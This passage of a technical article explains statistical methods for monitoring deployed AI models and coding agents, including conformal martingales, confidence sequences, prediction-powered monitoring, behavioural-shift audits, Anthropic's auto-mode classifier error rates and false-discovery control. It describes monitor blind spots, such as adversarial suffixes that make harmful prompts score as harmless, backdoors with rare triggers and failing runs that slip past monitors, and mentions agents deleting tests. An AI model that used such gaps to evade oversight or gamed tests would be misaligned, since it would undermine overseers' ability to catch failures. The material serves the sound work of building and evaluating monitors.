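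*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by weighting the old observations. Each observation's weight is the current share of its kind of input divided by the earlier share. In the example, JavaScript runs get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and Python runs get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The p-value is then the weighted share of runs with a higher score.

Suppose the calibration set contains 50 runs in each language, and 18 JavaScript runs and 2 Python runs score above a new run. Without the new run's own weight, the ordinary p-value is 20/100 = 0.20, and the weighted one is (18 × 1.6 + 2 × 0.4)/100 = 0.296. The weighted p-value is the share of clean runs that would score higher under the new mix. If the weights are right and the agent's behaviour in each language hasn't changed, the p-values are uniform again and the gambler can't expect to make money.

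WATCH monitors models that predict an outcome, and it scores each prediction by how far it was from the true outcome. Unlike Leong's monitors, it therefore needs the true outcome for each new observation. WATCH also runs another martingale on the inputs alone to decide when to start weighting. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for weighting to correct.

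Prinster and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts medical spending. They changed the mix of patients without making the model's 90% prediction intervals less reliable. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one didn't. In a test with photographs, a slight change in brightness set off the ordinary martingale but not the weighted one, which did raise an alarm when the change was severe. Weighting also added little delay in detecting changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. On three datasets, the average delay was between 116 and 190 observations with weights and between 115 and 192 without.

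The weights are unknown in practice, so WATCH estimates them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An alarm may therefore mean only that this classifier is poor. In one simulation, a simple linear classifier could not separate the two groups and caused an alarm, while a neural network learned the weights well enough to avoid it.

Weighting can also fail when the classifier used to estimate the weights separates old inputs from new ones too well. Leong used similar weights to adjust the four safety classifiers after an alarm. For three of them, the inputs had so many dimensions that a linear classifier separated old from new perfectly. Every old prompt then got the same minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect. Reducing the inputs to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights largely fixed this for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the jailbreak prompts. No weights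 can help, though, if the new inputs are of a kind that never occurs in the old data.

The proof for WATCH also requires that a new observation not depend on the order of earlier values, though it may depend on which values came before. Prinster and colleagues left this condition out of the first four versions of their paper, and then found a counterexample. In it, the first two scores are coin tosses, 0 or 1. If they differ, the third score repeats the second, and otherwise it is another coin toss. Even with exactly correct weights, a gambler who sees the second p-value can make an average profit of 8.3% by betting on the third. An agent that tends to repeat its latest step would give the gambler a similar advantage.

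WATCH also freezes its calibration set. To save computation, it stops adding new observations once the weighting starts, and its proof then covers only the first weighted p-value. Prinster and colleagues offer two ways to extend the proof to later p-values. The operator can draw a fresh calibration set for every new observation, which requires a lot of data, or assume that the calibration set is large enough to match the true distribution of scores exactly. With the second option, an alarm may also mean that the calibration set was too small.

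### Steps, runs and exchangeability

A coding agent reads files first, then edits code and runs tests. Shuffling these steps would produce a sequence that rarely occurs, so the steps are not exchangeable even when the agent is working normally.

Suppose a clean run has 20 file reads followed by 20 commands, and all the commands score higher than the reads. The company ranks each step against the earlier steps of the run and uses the bet 1.5 − p. The gambler's money shrinks a little during the reads and then grows quickly, because the first command ranks highest of 21 steps, the second is among the top two of 22, and so on. By the end of the run, the gambler typically has about 130 units, above the alarm threshold of 20.

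The barrier monitor remained valid when steps depended on each other because its null hypothesis concerned only the next step, given the past. Exchangeability requires every ordering of the data to be equally likely, so an agent that works in a sensible order violates it. The resulting alarm is statistically correct, but the company learns nothing new from it about the agent's behaviour.

Prompts in a chat service have the same problem, because several may come from one conversation. Leong recommends sampling across independent conversations and warns that taking fewer prompts from each conversation may reduce dependence without making the stream exchangeable.

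The company can avoid dependence between scores from the same run by using one number per run, such as the highest score. This works if each run starts afresh and the bug reports arrive in no particular order, but not if the agent keeps notes from earlier runs or engineers give it the easy reports first. Retries of the same task should count as one observation, as in Gao's audit.

Shuffling each day's runs before ranking them would remove any effect of their order within the day, but not differences between days. It would also hide a change that happened at noon until later data confirmed it.

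Using whole runs also leaves far fewer observations. A monitor that needs 40 observations to detect a change would need 40 runs instead of 40 steps, which is 800 steps for an agent that takes 20 per run. The monitor also can't use a run until it ends, so the company would still need a monitor like E-valuator to stop runs early. Neither Leong nor Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on agent runs, and Prinster and colleagues leave agents to future work.

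### What the company can conclude from an alarm

If the runs were exchangeable before, an alarm from the shift test is evidence that the recent scores no longer follow the old distribution. The false-alarm guarantee for the old threshold depended on that distribution, so the company can no longer trust the guarantee. The actual false-alarm rate may be higher, lower or the same. For example, if typical scores rise from 0.1 to 0.2 but the share of clean runs above the threshold of 0.8 stays the same, a shift test will eventually raise an alarm even though the false-alarm rate hasn't changed.

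An alarm also does not show that harm has increased. Leong first calibrated the sliding window on harmless prompts from one collection, where its false-alarm rate was 4.3% per stream. The rate rose to 23.4% on a harmless mix of general prompts, code, creative writing and longer conversations. Calibrating on that mix lowered it to 2.6%. A mistake in the main experiment had a similar effect. The software cut every new text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in two-thirds of the long conversations. The monitor still detected the change in at least 31 of 40 streams for every classifier.

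Inputs can also change without triggering an alarm. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts whose gibberish suffixes had caused DeBERTa to give them low scores. Most scored around 0.01, like the harmless prompts, and the sliding window missed the change in 38 of 40 trials. Twenty-two prompts are few for a window of 100 or 200, but a monitor that uses only the scores can't detect an attack that makes harmful prompts score like harmless ones. Llama Guard gave the same prompts much higher scores than harmless ones, and the monitor detected the change in 14 of 40 trials.

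After an alarm, the company should have engineers check a sample of recent runs. If the sample includes at least 59 independent clean runs, the company can use them to set a new threshold with the order-statistic method. It shouldn't replace the old calibration scores with all the new ones, because if the agent has started deleting tests, the new threshold would be high enough to let the deletions through. The checked sample would also give a first estimate of how often the agent now misbehaves, but the company would need to test the outcomes themselves to find out whether that rate has risen.

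## Testing whether a deployed system's failure rate has risen

A test for distribution shift can raise an alarm even if the agent works as well as before. A company that checks the outcomes of its runs can test directly whether the agent has become less reliable. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the operator sets.

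Suppose engineers at the software company count a run as failed if the patch is broken or the agent deleted a test. About 2% of runs failed in the past, and the company would accept 3%, so its tolerance is 1 percentage point. The null hypothesis is that the average failure rate since monitoring began has never been more than 1 point above the old rate. If a new customer's JavaScript projects raise the rate to 2.5%, this hypothesis is still true, but a test of exchangeability would eventually raise an alarm.

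### Confidence sequences

The company has to estimate both the old and new failure rates from runs that engineers have checked. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time if the company computes it only once. The anytime-valid version, called a confidence sequence, gives a new interval after each observation. The probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95%.

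To detect a rise, it needs only the lower ends of the intervals. Let each run have a loss between 0 and 1, in this case 1 for a failed run and 0 for a good one. After t runs, the lower limit is

L = average loss − (ln(1/δ) + ψV) / (λt).

Here δ is the probability that the limit is ever too high, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the company fixes in advance. V is the sum of the squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it, and ψ is −ln(1 − λ) − λ. This is the constant-λ version of a bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas use.

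The formula for L comes from a betting argument. If R is the true average failure rate so far, then exp(λt(average loss − R) − ψV) is an e-process, so by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and solving for R gives the lower bound L. The bound holds even if the failure rate drifts from run to run, because R is the average over all runs so far.

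The company has checked 1,000 old runs and found 20 failures. It allows a 2.5% risk of error for the old rate and 2.5% for the new one. The exact binomial upper limit for the old rate is then 3.07%, and adding the tolerance gives an alarm threshold of 4.07%. (Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores how rare failures are, would put the old rate's upper limit at 6.3%.)

With λ = 0.3, ψ is 0.057, and ln(1/δ) is 3.69. If 40 of the first 500 new runs fail, V is about 37 and

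L = 8% − (3.69 + 0.057 × 37) / (0.3 × 500) = 8% − 3.87% = 4.13%,

which is just enough for an alarm. If 32 of the first 400 had failed, the observed rate would also be 8%, but L would be only 3.5%.

If the null hypothesis is true, L can exceed 4.07% only if L is above the true new rate or 3.07% is below the true old rate. Each of these errors has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

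The next table shows roughly how many new runs the engineers must check before the alarm goes off, if the failure rate is high from the first monitored run. In the last column, the company tests whether the new rate exceeds 3% without estimating the old rate, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow.

| New failure rate | Old rate estimated from 1,000 runs | Fixed limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | 190 |
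| 8% | 480 | 280 |
| 6% | 1,400 | 520 |
| 5% | Over 30,000 | 900 |

When the rise is small, uncertainty about the old rate adds many runs to the time needed to detect it. The choice of λ also affects detection time. With λ = 0.16, the company would detect a rise to 5% after about 4,600 runs, but detecting a rise to 8% would take 700 runs instead of 480. For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas average over many values of λ, which avoids having to choose one but requires a numerical calculation.

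A long period at the old failure rate also delays the alarm, because the null hypothesis is about the average failure rate since monitoring began. If 1,000 runs at the old rate come first, the company needs about 1,450 runs at 8% to trigger the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every run and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The guarantee then becomes that the average number of runs before a false alarm (the average run length) is at least 1/δ, which is only 20 runs at δ = 5%.

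### What the first experiments tested

The original experiments used small classifiers and simulated data. In the main experiment with real images, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, moved sideways or covered with a zigzag. They set the tolerance at 10 points, supplied the images in batches of 50 and repeated each test 50 times. Only the digits moved sideways set off the alarm consistently, though people can still read them easily. In a similar test with foggy photographs, only the thickest fog set it off consistently.

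They also simulated conformal martingales like those in the previous section. The martingales behaved much the same under slow drift whether the drift was harmful or harmless. When the harmful data were there from the start, the martingales didn't react, because those data were exchangeable with one another.

Later researchers mostly kept this structure of two bounds and a tolerance, and tried to reduce the number of labels it needs.

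### Slow and unreliable labels

If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check a run, labeling the 480 runs needed to detect a rise to 8% takes 120 hours, nearly all of it spent on runs that did not fail.

Labels can also arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make, and in medicine it can last years. A delay doesn't invalidate the false-alarm guarantee as long as the company waits for all the labels in a batch. Suppose the company learns of failures within a day but confirms a success only after ten days without complaints. Every label it receives in the first week would then be a failure, and a monitor that used labels as they arrived would raise an alarm immediately.

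Labeling errors distort the comparison less if their rates stay the same. Suppose engineers wrongly fail 1% of good runs and overlook 10% of bad ones. A true failure rate of 2% then appears as 2.8%, and a true rate of 8% appears as 8.1%. Because the same error rates affect both measurements, the measured rise is only slightly too small. But if a new reviewer wrongly fails 3% of good runs, the same agent's recorded failure rate goes from 2.8% to 4.7%, an increase larger than the whole tolerance. Having the new reviewer recheck some old runs would reveal the change in labeling.

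### Predicted errors instead of labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no labels after deployment. The method trains a second model on old, labelled data to predict how large the first model's errors will be. It flags an input as a probable large error when the prediction exceeds a chosen cut-off. Because the predictions are poor, it monitors the share of inputs flagged rather than the average predicted error.

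Suppose such a model flagged 2% of the company's old runs. Failures it flagged made up 1.6% of all old runs, and good runs it flagged made up 0.4%. It now flags 6% of runs. If good runs it flags still make up at most 0.4% of all runs, then at least 5.6% of runs must be failing, well above the 3% that the company accepts. The actual test also subtracts margins for sampling error, including one from a confidence sequence for the share of runs flagged.

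This conclusion depends on an extra assumption, that flagged inputs with small errors do not become more common after deployment. The assumption would fail if a new customer had harmless projects that look suspicious. The 6% could then consist of 1.6% failing runs and 4.4% good ones, and the alarm would be false. In the experiments, the assumption held in only about half of the cases. The violation was often below 1 percentage point, which Amoukou and colleagues consider small, but 1 point is the company's entire tolerance.

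Tests of the method used over 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets about houses, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They also used real differences between US states and years in census data, where the model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000.

| Data | What the monitor tracked | Detection rate | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Share flagged | 83% | 11% |
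| Artificial shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Share flagged | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

On the census data, the alarms based on flags came an average of about 430 observations after the shift. The last column depends on how many of the shifts were harmful, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm probability that the theorem bounds. In a separate check on the health data, which comes closer to measuring that probability, none of 1,700 tests raised an alarm during the first 1,000 observations, before any shift had occurred.

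The results in the table also come from a more sensitive variant, which compares only the share of correctly flagged errors before and after deployment. An alarm from this variant doesn't prove that the total number of errors has risen, because the second model may just be recognising more of them. The original test, which does concern the total, detected no shifts in the housing data.

No method of this kind can detect a rise in errors that leaves the inputs unchanged. Solozobov used about 590,000 card transactions to simulate periods of 30 to 180 days without labels. Monitoring detected every change in the transactions' features, but it missed cases where the features stayed the same and different transactions became fraudulent. A coding agent's record usually changes when its behaviour does, but the second model may not have been trained on the new kind of failure and may predict a low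 error for it.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few labels

A compromise is to let a language model judge every run and have engineers check a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced this form of monitoring in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They combined Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method that uses a small labelled sample to remove the bias of a model's predictions.

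Suppose the judge fails 9% of 1,000 unchecked runs. Engineers check another 100 runs, chosen at random, and find 4 failures where the judge reported 10. The judge's rate in this sample is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 9% − 6% = 3%. In general, the estimate for a batch is

engineers' rate on checked runs + η × (judge's rate on unchecked runs − judge's rate on checked runs).

The two judge rates have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, because its verdicts on the checked runs show whether the engineers drew an unusual sample. The number η sets the judge's weight. The monitor may learn η from earlier batches but must fix it before seeing the current one.

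The extra requirement is a new random sample of labels in every batch. Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee assumption-free because it holds regardless of the quality of the judge or the form of the shift, but it still requires the engineers to sample at random. If the engineers check only the runs that finish quickly, for example, the two judge rates no longer cancel.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* reports a simulation with a Python library that implements the method. Each of 250 streams had 100 batches of 160 items, with human labels for 40 items per batch. The true failure rate was 30%, the judge's verdicts put it at 35%, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones was 0.85. With η = 1, a batch estimate is about as precise as one from 59 human labels alone. With η = 0.61, the best value here, it is about as precise as one from 87.

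The monitors were meant to raise an alarm when the failure rate exceeded 35%, with a false-alarm rate of at most 20% per stream. The corrected judge and a monitor that used only labels both had false-alarm rates near zero, partly because the clean streams had a failure rate of 30%. Streams at exactly 35% would have been a harder test. Checking each batch with an ordinary confidence interval pushed the false-alarm rate above 20% before the end of the stream. When the failure rate jumped by between 12.5 and 22.5 percentage points, the corrected judge detected the jump more often and sooner than the monitor that used only labels.

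The company monitors a much lower failure rate, so it should keep its batches small. Zhang and colleagues' confidence sequence treats each batch's estimate as a single observation. After t batches, the lower limit is at least ln(1/δ)/t below the average estimate, even if every estimate is exact. For a failure rate of 8% and a threshold of 4.07%, an alarm therefore needs at least 94 batches. If η may be as high as 1, a batch estimate can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, which triples the gap and raises the minimum to about 280 batches. At 40 labels per batch, the test would need over 11,000 labels, compared with 480 for the company's original test. With one checked run per batch, the minimum is about 280 labels.

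### Two versions of a model, the same prompts

When a supplier announces an update, the company doesn't have to wait for failures in use. It can give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare the results. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turn this into a betting test. Both versions answer each prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. Let b be the old version's score and b′ the new one's. The gambler's money is multiplied by

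(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

The function φ is a small neural network whose output stays between −0.5 and 0.5. After each batch, the test retrains φ on all the scores so far to make the bets grow as fast as possible, then uses it on the next batch. The network thus learns what distinguishes the two versions, which may be a higher average or a few extreme answers.

The tolerance ε limits how far the versions may differ. Richter and colleagues define the distance between them as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all permitted networks. If this distance is at most ε, the expected value of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε). The bet is therefore fair or unfavourable, and an alarm at 20 units has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

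If scores are 0 for success and 1 for failure, an ε of 0.01 corresponds to a tolerance of 1 percentage point. Suppose the old version fails 2% of tasks and the new one 8%, independently of each other. Once φ gives the best bet, the money grows by about 1% per task, so it takes about 300 tasks to reach 20, compared with 150 without a tolerance. The company would have to run and score both versions on all of these tasks.

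Richter and colleagues first tested for any change, with ε = 0. They took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and fine-tuned each to undo its safety training, saving ten versions along the way. They compared the toxicity of each version's answers with that of the original model's on up to 2,000 prompts, and repeated the test 48 times per version. Even for the versions closest to the original, almost 80% of the tests raised an alarm. The more a version differed, the fewer prompts the test needed.

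The false-alarm tests compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In 24 tests of 4,000 prompts per model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one alarm. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would also raise at most one alarm in 24 tries about 29% of the time.

Richter and colleagues next trained Llama 3 on harmless tasks such as classification and translation, which made its answers somewhat more toxic. With ε set to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, the test detected all five retrained versions every time. As ε approached a version's true distance, the detection rate fell. For one version, 3 of 24 tests raised an alarm at two values of ε that should have permitted the change. If the true false alarm rate were 5%, the probability of three or more false alarms would be 11.6%. Richter and colleagues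 give a probability of at most 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three. Chance could explain the result, and so could a small error in the estimated distance.

The last experiment compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, on translations from English into Spanish and French. It set ε to 0.0072, the estimated difference between Llama 3's own translations with and without a few examples in the prompt. In nearly all of 32 repetitions, the test raised an alarm within 100 samples.

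The change that set off these alarms was an improvement, since Aya's average quality score was 0.297, compared with 0.168 for Llama 3. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't suited to detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a rare trigger. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, both versions give the same kinds of answers.

### Runs that the monitor has stopped

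The tests that rely on labels require the labelled runs to be representative of all runs, but runs that a monitor halts never get a label.

Suppose the agent's failure rate has risen from 2% to 8%, so 80 of the next 1,000 runs would fail. The monitor stops 60 of these and also 40 good runs. Of the 900 runs that finish, 20 fail, which is 2.2%. The company sees almost the same failure rate as before, although its agent now fails four times as often. The 2.2% correctly measures the damage that gets past the monitor, but it is a poor measure of how often the agent itself fails. A small change that helps failing runs avoid the monitor could suddenly make the damage much worse.

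The company can correct the estimate by letting a random 10% of the halted runs finish, preferably in an isolated copy of the repository where they can't do any damage. Of the 100 halted runs, about 10 then finish and 6 of these fail. Each one stands for ten halted runs, so it gets a weight of 10, and the estimate is

(20 + 6 × 10) / 1,000 = 8%.

Survey statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. It is correct on average, whatever the monitor's accuracy, because a run with a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen counts ten times if it is chosen. But the estimate varies more. If 8 of the 10 runs fail instead of 6, it becomes 10%.

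The confidence sequence still works if the company divides the weighted losses by the largest weight, so that they lie between 0 and 1 again, and then multiplies the resulting limit by that weight. The table shows how long the company would wait for an alarm at the 4.07% threshold, with the best λ for each row.

| Halted runs allowed to finish | Weight | Standard error after 1,000 runs | Runs until the alarm | Failing runs allowed to finish by then |
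|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 points | 4,100 | 25 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.6 points | 1,700 | 25 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 points | 880 | 26 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.9 points | 470 | 28 |

The last column hardly changes. The test needs about the same number of failures whatever share of halted runs a company lets finish, so a lower share mainly makes the test take longer. During normal operation, however, a lower share also lets through fewer failures that the monitor could have prevented. If the halted runs finish in an isolated copy, there is little reason to choose a low share except the cost of running and checking them.

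Weighting can also let engineers check fewer of the runs that no alarm interrupted. Suppose they check half of the halted runs, after letting them finish in isolation, and a tenth of the others. They then check 140 of the 1,000 runs and find about 30 failures among the halted ones and 2 among the rest. Weighting these failures by 2 and 10 gives an estimate of (30 × 2 + 2 × 10)/1,000, again 8%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Checking 140 runs chosen at random would give a standard error of 2.3 points, because fewer of them would be failures.

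The weights work only if the company selects the runs to check at random and records each run's probability of selection. If an engineer picks the most interesting alarms instead, no weighting can correct the sample, because nobody knows how likely each run was to be picked. Every run must also have some chance of selection. For example, if the company always stops a run after the agent opens a password file, it can't learn how such runs would have ended.

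The company can use the same sample to estimate how often the monitor interrupts good work. In the first example, 4 of the 10 runs that the company allowed to finish were good, so about 40 of the 100 halted runs were good. The monitor therefore raised false alarms on about 4.3% of the 920 good runs.

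## How many alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare

In the last example, the company's monitor interrupted about 4.3% of good runs, and 60 of its 100 alarms were correct. So many were correct because the agent was failing on 8% of its runs. If the agent failed on one run in 10,000, and the monitor still caught three-quarters of the failures and interrupted the same percentage of good runs, only about one alarm in 580 would be correct.

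### Error rates of monitors in use

Anthropic publishes error rates for a monitor of its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor, a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked. For most other tool calls, such as shell commands and web requests, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's calls so far and decides whether to allow the next one. A quick filter first passes or flags each call, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged ones.

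| | Harmless calls blocked | Real dangerous calls missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate per tool call, on 10,000 calls from its own employees' sessions, so the classifier blocked about 40. This is an observed proportion, not a guarantee, and other customers' calls may differ. Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 calls include the reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among checked calls is higher. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 dangerous calls. If 9 of the 52 got through, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

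The chance of a false block per session matters more to a user than the chance per call. If calls were independent, a session with 100 checked calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, contained a block. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate, although false blocks alone could produce it if a session had 26 checked calls. A false block also disrupts the user less than a halted run would. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

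Anthropic has also published figures for its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for dangerous requests, such as for help with chemical weapons. The 2025 version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes as not statistically significant. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* repeats the figure without that caveat and describes it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the successor refused 0.05% of production traffic. This figure includes correct refusals, so the system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic.

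All these rates depend on the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26.05% on the harder chemistry questions of GPQA. A chemistry department would therefore see a very different false-positive rate from the average user. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of auto mode with 128 scenarios about tasks such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions and let through 115 of 142 dangerous ones. The account is second-hand and a language model did most of the labelling, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But one would expect much higher error rates than on everyday traffic, because the scenarios deliberately varied how vague and how risky the requests were.

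### The arithmetic of rare misbehaviour

Suppose the software company has grown and its agents now complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% per run and a detection rate of 90%. It catches 9 of the bad runs and raises about 1,000 false alarms (1% of the 99,990 good runs). Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If an engineer needs 15 minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes 252 hours a day, which is full-time work for 32 people.

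A higher detection rate barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the monitor caught all 10 bad runs, that share would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. A lower false-alarm rate raises it much more, as the table shows for a detection rate of 90%.

| False-alarm rate per run | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
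| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Stefan Axelsson made this point in 1999 about intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer records. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) applies it to filters that governments use to block internet traffic. If the filter's false-positive rate is at least as large as the share of traffic the censor is looking for, much or nearly all of what it blocks will be harmless.

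The same calculation is simpler with odds:

correct alarms / false alarms = (bad runs / good runs) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

For auto mode, the last factor is 83% / 0.4%, or about 208. The quick filter contributes a factor of 11 and the slower check a factor of 19, and these multiply, so the two stages together achieve more than either could alone. Even so, if one call in 10,000 were dangerous, only about one block in 49 would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, about one call in 200 would have to be dangerous.

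A company can't easily prove that its false-alarm rate is low enough, either. The minimum-sample formula for order-statistic thresholds requires about 30,000 independent clean runs to guarantee a rate of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence, and about 300,000 for 0.001%. The monitor would also have to keep detecting misbehaviour at such a strict threshold, and most of the monitors in Gao's audit caught well under 90% of bad units even with a false-alarm limit of 5%.

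Reviewers who see mostly harmless cases may also stop looking carefully and dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands, and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and people may be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment.

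### False discovery rate

The company could limit the false discovery rate instead of the false-alarm rate per run. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms so far, where the share counts as zero if there have been no alarms.

A per-run guarantee can't limit this rate, because it doesn't depend on how many runs are bad. If the agent never misbehaves, every alarm is false. The share of false alarms is then 100% if the monitor raises any alarm and 0% otherwise, so the expected share, called the false discovery rate, equals the probability of any alarm. A procedure that keeps the false discovery rate below 10% on every stream must therefore have less than a 10% chance of ever raising an alarm on a stream without misbehaviour. It can accept weaker evidence for an alarm only after it has raised some alarms.

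Under a 10% limit, far fewer than 90% of the alarms engineers receive may be correct. Suppose the company restarts its procedure every morning, and the agent behaves well for 100 days. If there is one alarm on each of 10 days and none on the other 90, the share of false alarms is 100% on those 10 days and counts as 0% on the rest. The daily average is 10%, which is within the limit, but all 10 alarms are false. The rarer misbehaviour is, the more days there are on which any alarm would be false.

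### e-LOND on five runs

Ziyu Xu and Aaditya Ramdas introduced a procedure called e-LOND in 2024, which limits the false discovery rate while runs keep arriving. The company needs one e-value for each run, such as the gambler's final amount of money. It also chooses weights g_1, g_2 and so on, which are never negative and add up to at most 1. Run number t sets off an alarm if its e-value is at least

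1 / (α × g_t × (R + 1)),

where α is the limit on the false discovery rate and R is the number of earlier alarms. With α = 10% and the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), which add up to 1, the threshold is 10 × t(t + 1)/(R + 1).

| Run | e-value | Weight | Earlier alarms | Threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/2 | 0 | 20 | No |
| 2 | 75 | 1/6 | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1/12 | 1 | 60 | No |
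| 4 | 130 | 1/20 | 1 | 100 | Yes |
| 5 | 90 | 1/30 | 2 | 100 | No |

Run 4 sets off an alarm only because run 2 did. Without that earlier alarm, run 4's threshold would have been 200. Run 5 has more evidence against it than run 2 did, but it comes later and gets no alarm.

If runs never overlap, the monitor has each run's threshold when the run starts, so it can stop the agent as soon as the run's e-process reaches that threshold.

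### Why dependence between runs doesn't matter

Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2026), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, give a short proof that e-LOND works. Suppose a clean run with e-value e sets off an alarm after R earlier ones. From then on there are at least R + 1 alarms, so this false alarm makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of them. Because e reached the threshold, 1/(R + 1) is at most α × g_t × e. Adding this up over all clean runs gives

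share of false alarms ≤ α × (sum of g_t × e_t over the clean runs).

Each clean run's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so the expected share of alarms that are false is at most α.

The proof relies on the expected value of a sum being the sum of the expected values, which is true however strongly the terms depend on one another. If ten retries of one bug report all involve the same odd files, their e-values may all be high and cause a burst of false alarms. The bound still holds because such bursts must be rare enough to keep every expected value at or below 1. It also holds at every moment of the stream, so the company can pause after its hundredth alarm to review the results without losing the guarantee.

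P-values give this protection only with an added assumption about their dependence or a looser bound. The best-known method for them, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, keeps the false discovery rate below α if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a certain way. If they can depend on each other in any way, the bound for K runs is α × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), which is about 12 times α for 100,000 runs.

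e-LOND's guarantee depends on the e-values being valid. If errors in E-valuator's estimated ratio raised the expected e-value on clean runs to 1.5, the limit of 10% would become 15%.

Calibration sets of ordinary size are also too small to produce strong evidence. If the company ranks each new run against 99 clean ones, a clean run has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, so an e-value based on the rank can be at most 100. In the example, the threshold for run 3 would be 120 if the monitor had raised no alarm before it, and from that run on the monitor could never raise its first alarm.

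### What a long quiet period does to the threshold

The weights must shrink because they can add up to at most 1 over an endless stream, so the threshold rises as long as no alarm raises R. With the weights from the example, it is about 100,000 at run 100 and 10 million at run 1,000. By run 100,000, after one day without alarms across the fleet, it is 100 billion. If all 20 commands in a run then failed, the gambler who triples the money after every failed command would have 3.5 billion, which is still too little for the monitor to raise an alarm.

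If the company knows that it will have 100,000 runs a day, it can give each a weight of 1/100,000 and start again every morning. The threshold is then 1 million for the first alarm of the day, 500,000 for the second and 100,000 for the tenth. These thresholds are still very large, but any method needs strong evidence when misbehaviour is rare. If one run in 10,000 is bad, it takes a likelihood ratio of about 90,000 to make a particular run 90% likely to be bad. e-LOND sets thresholds of a similar size without using the base rate.

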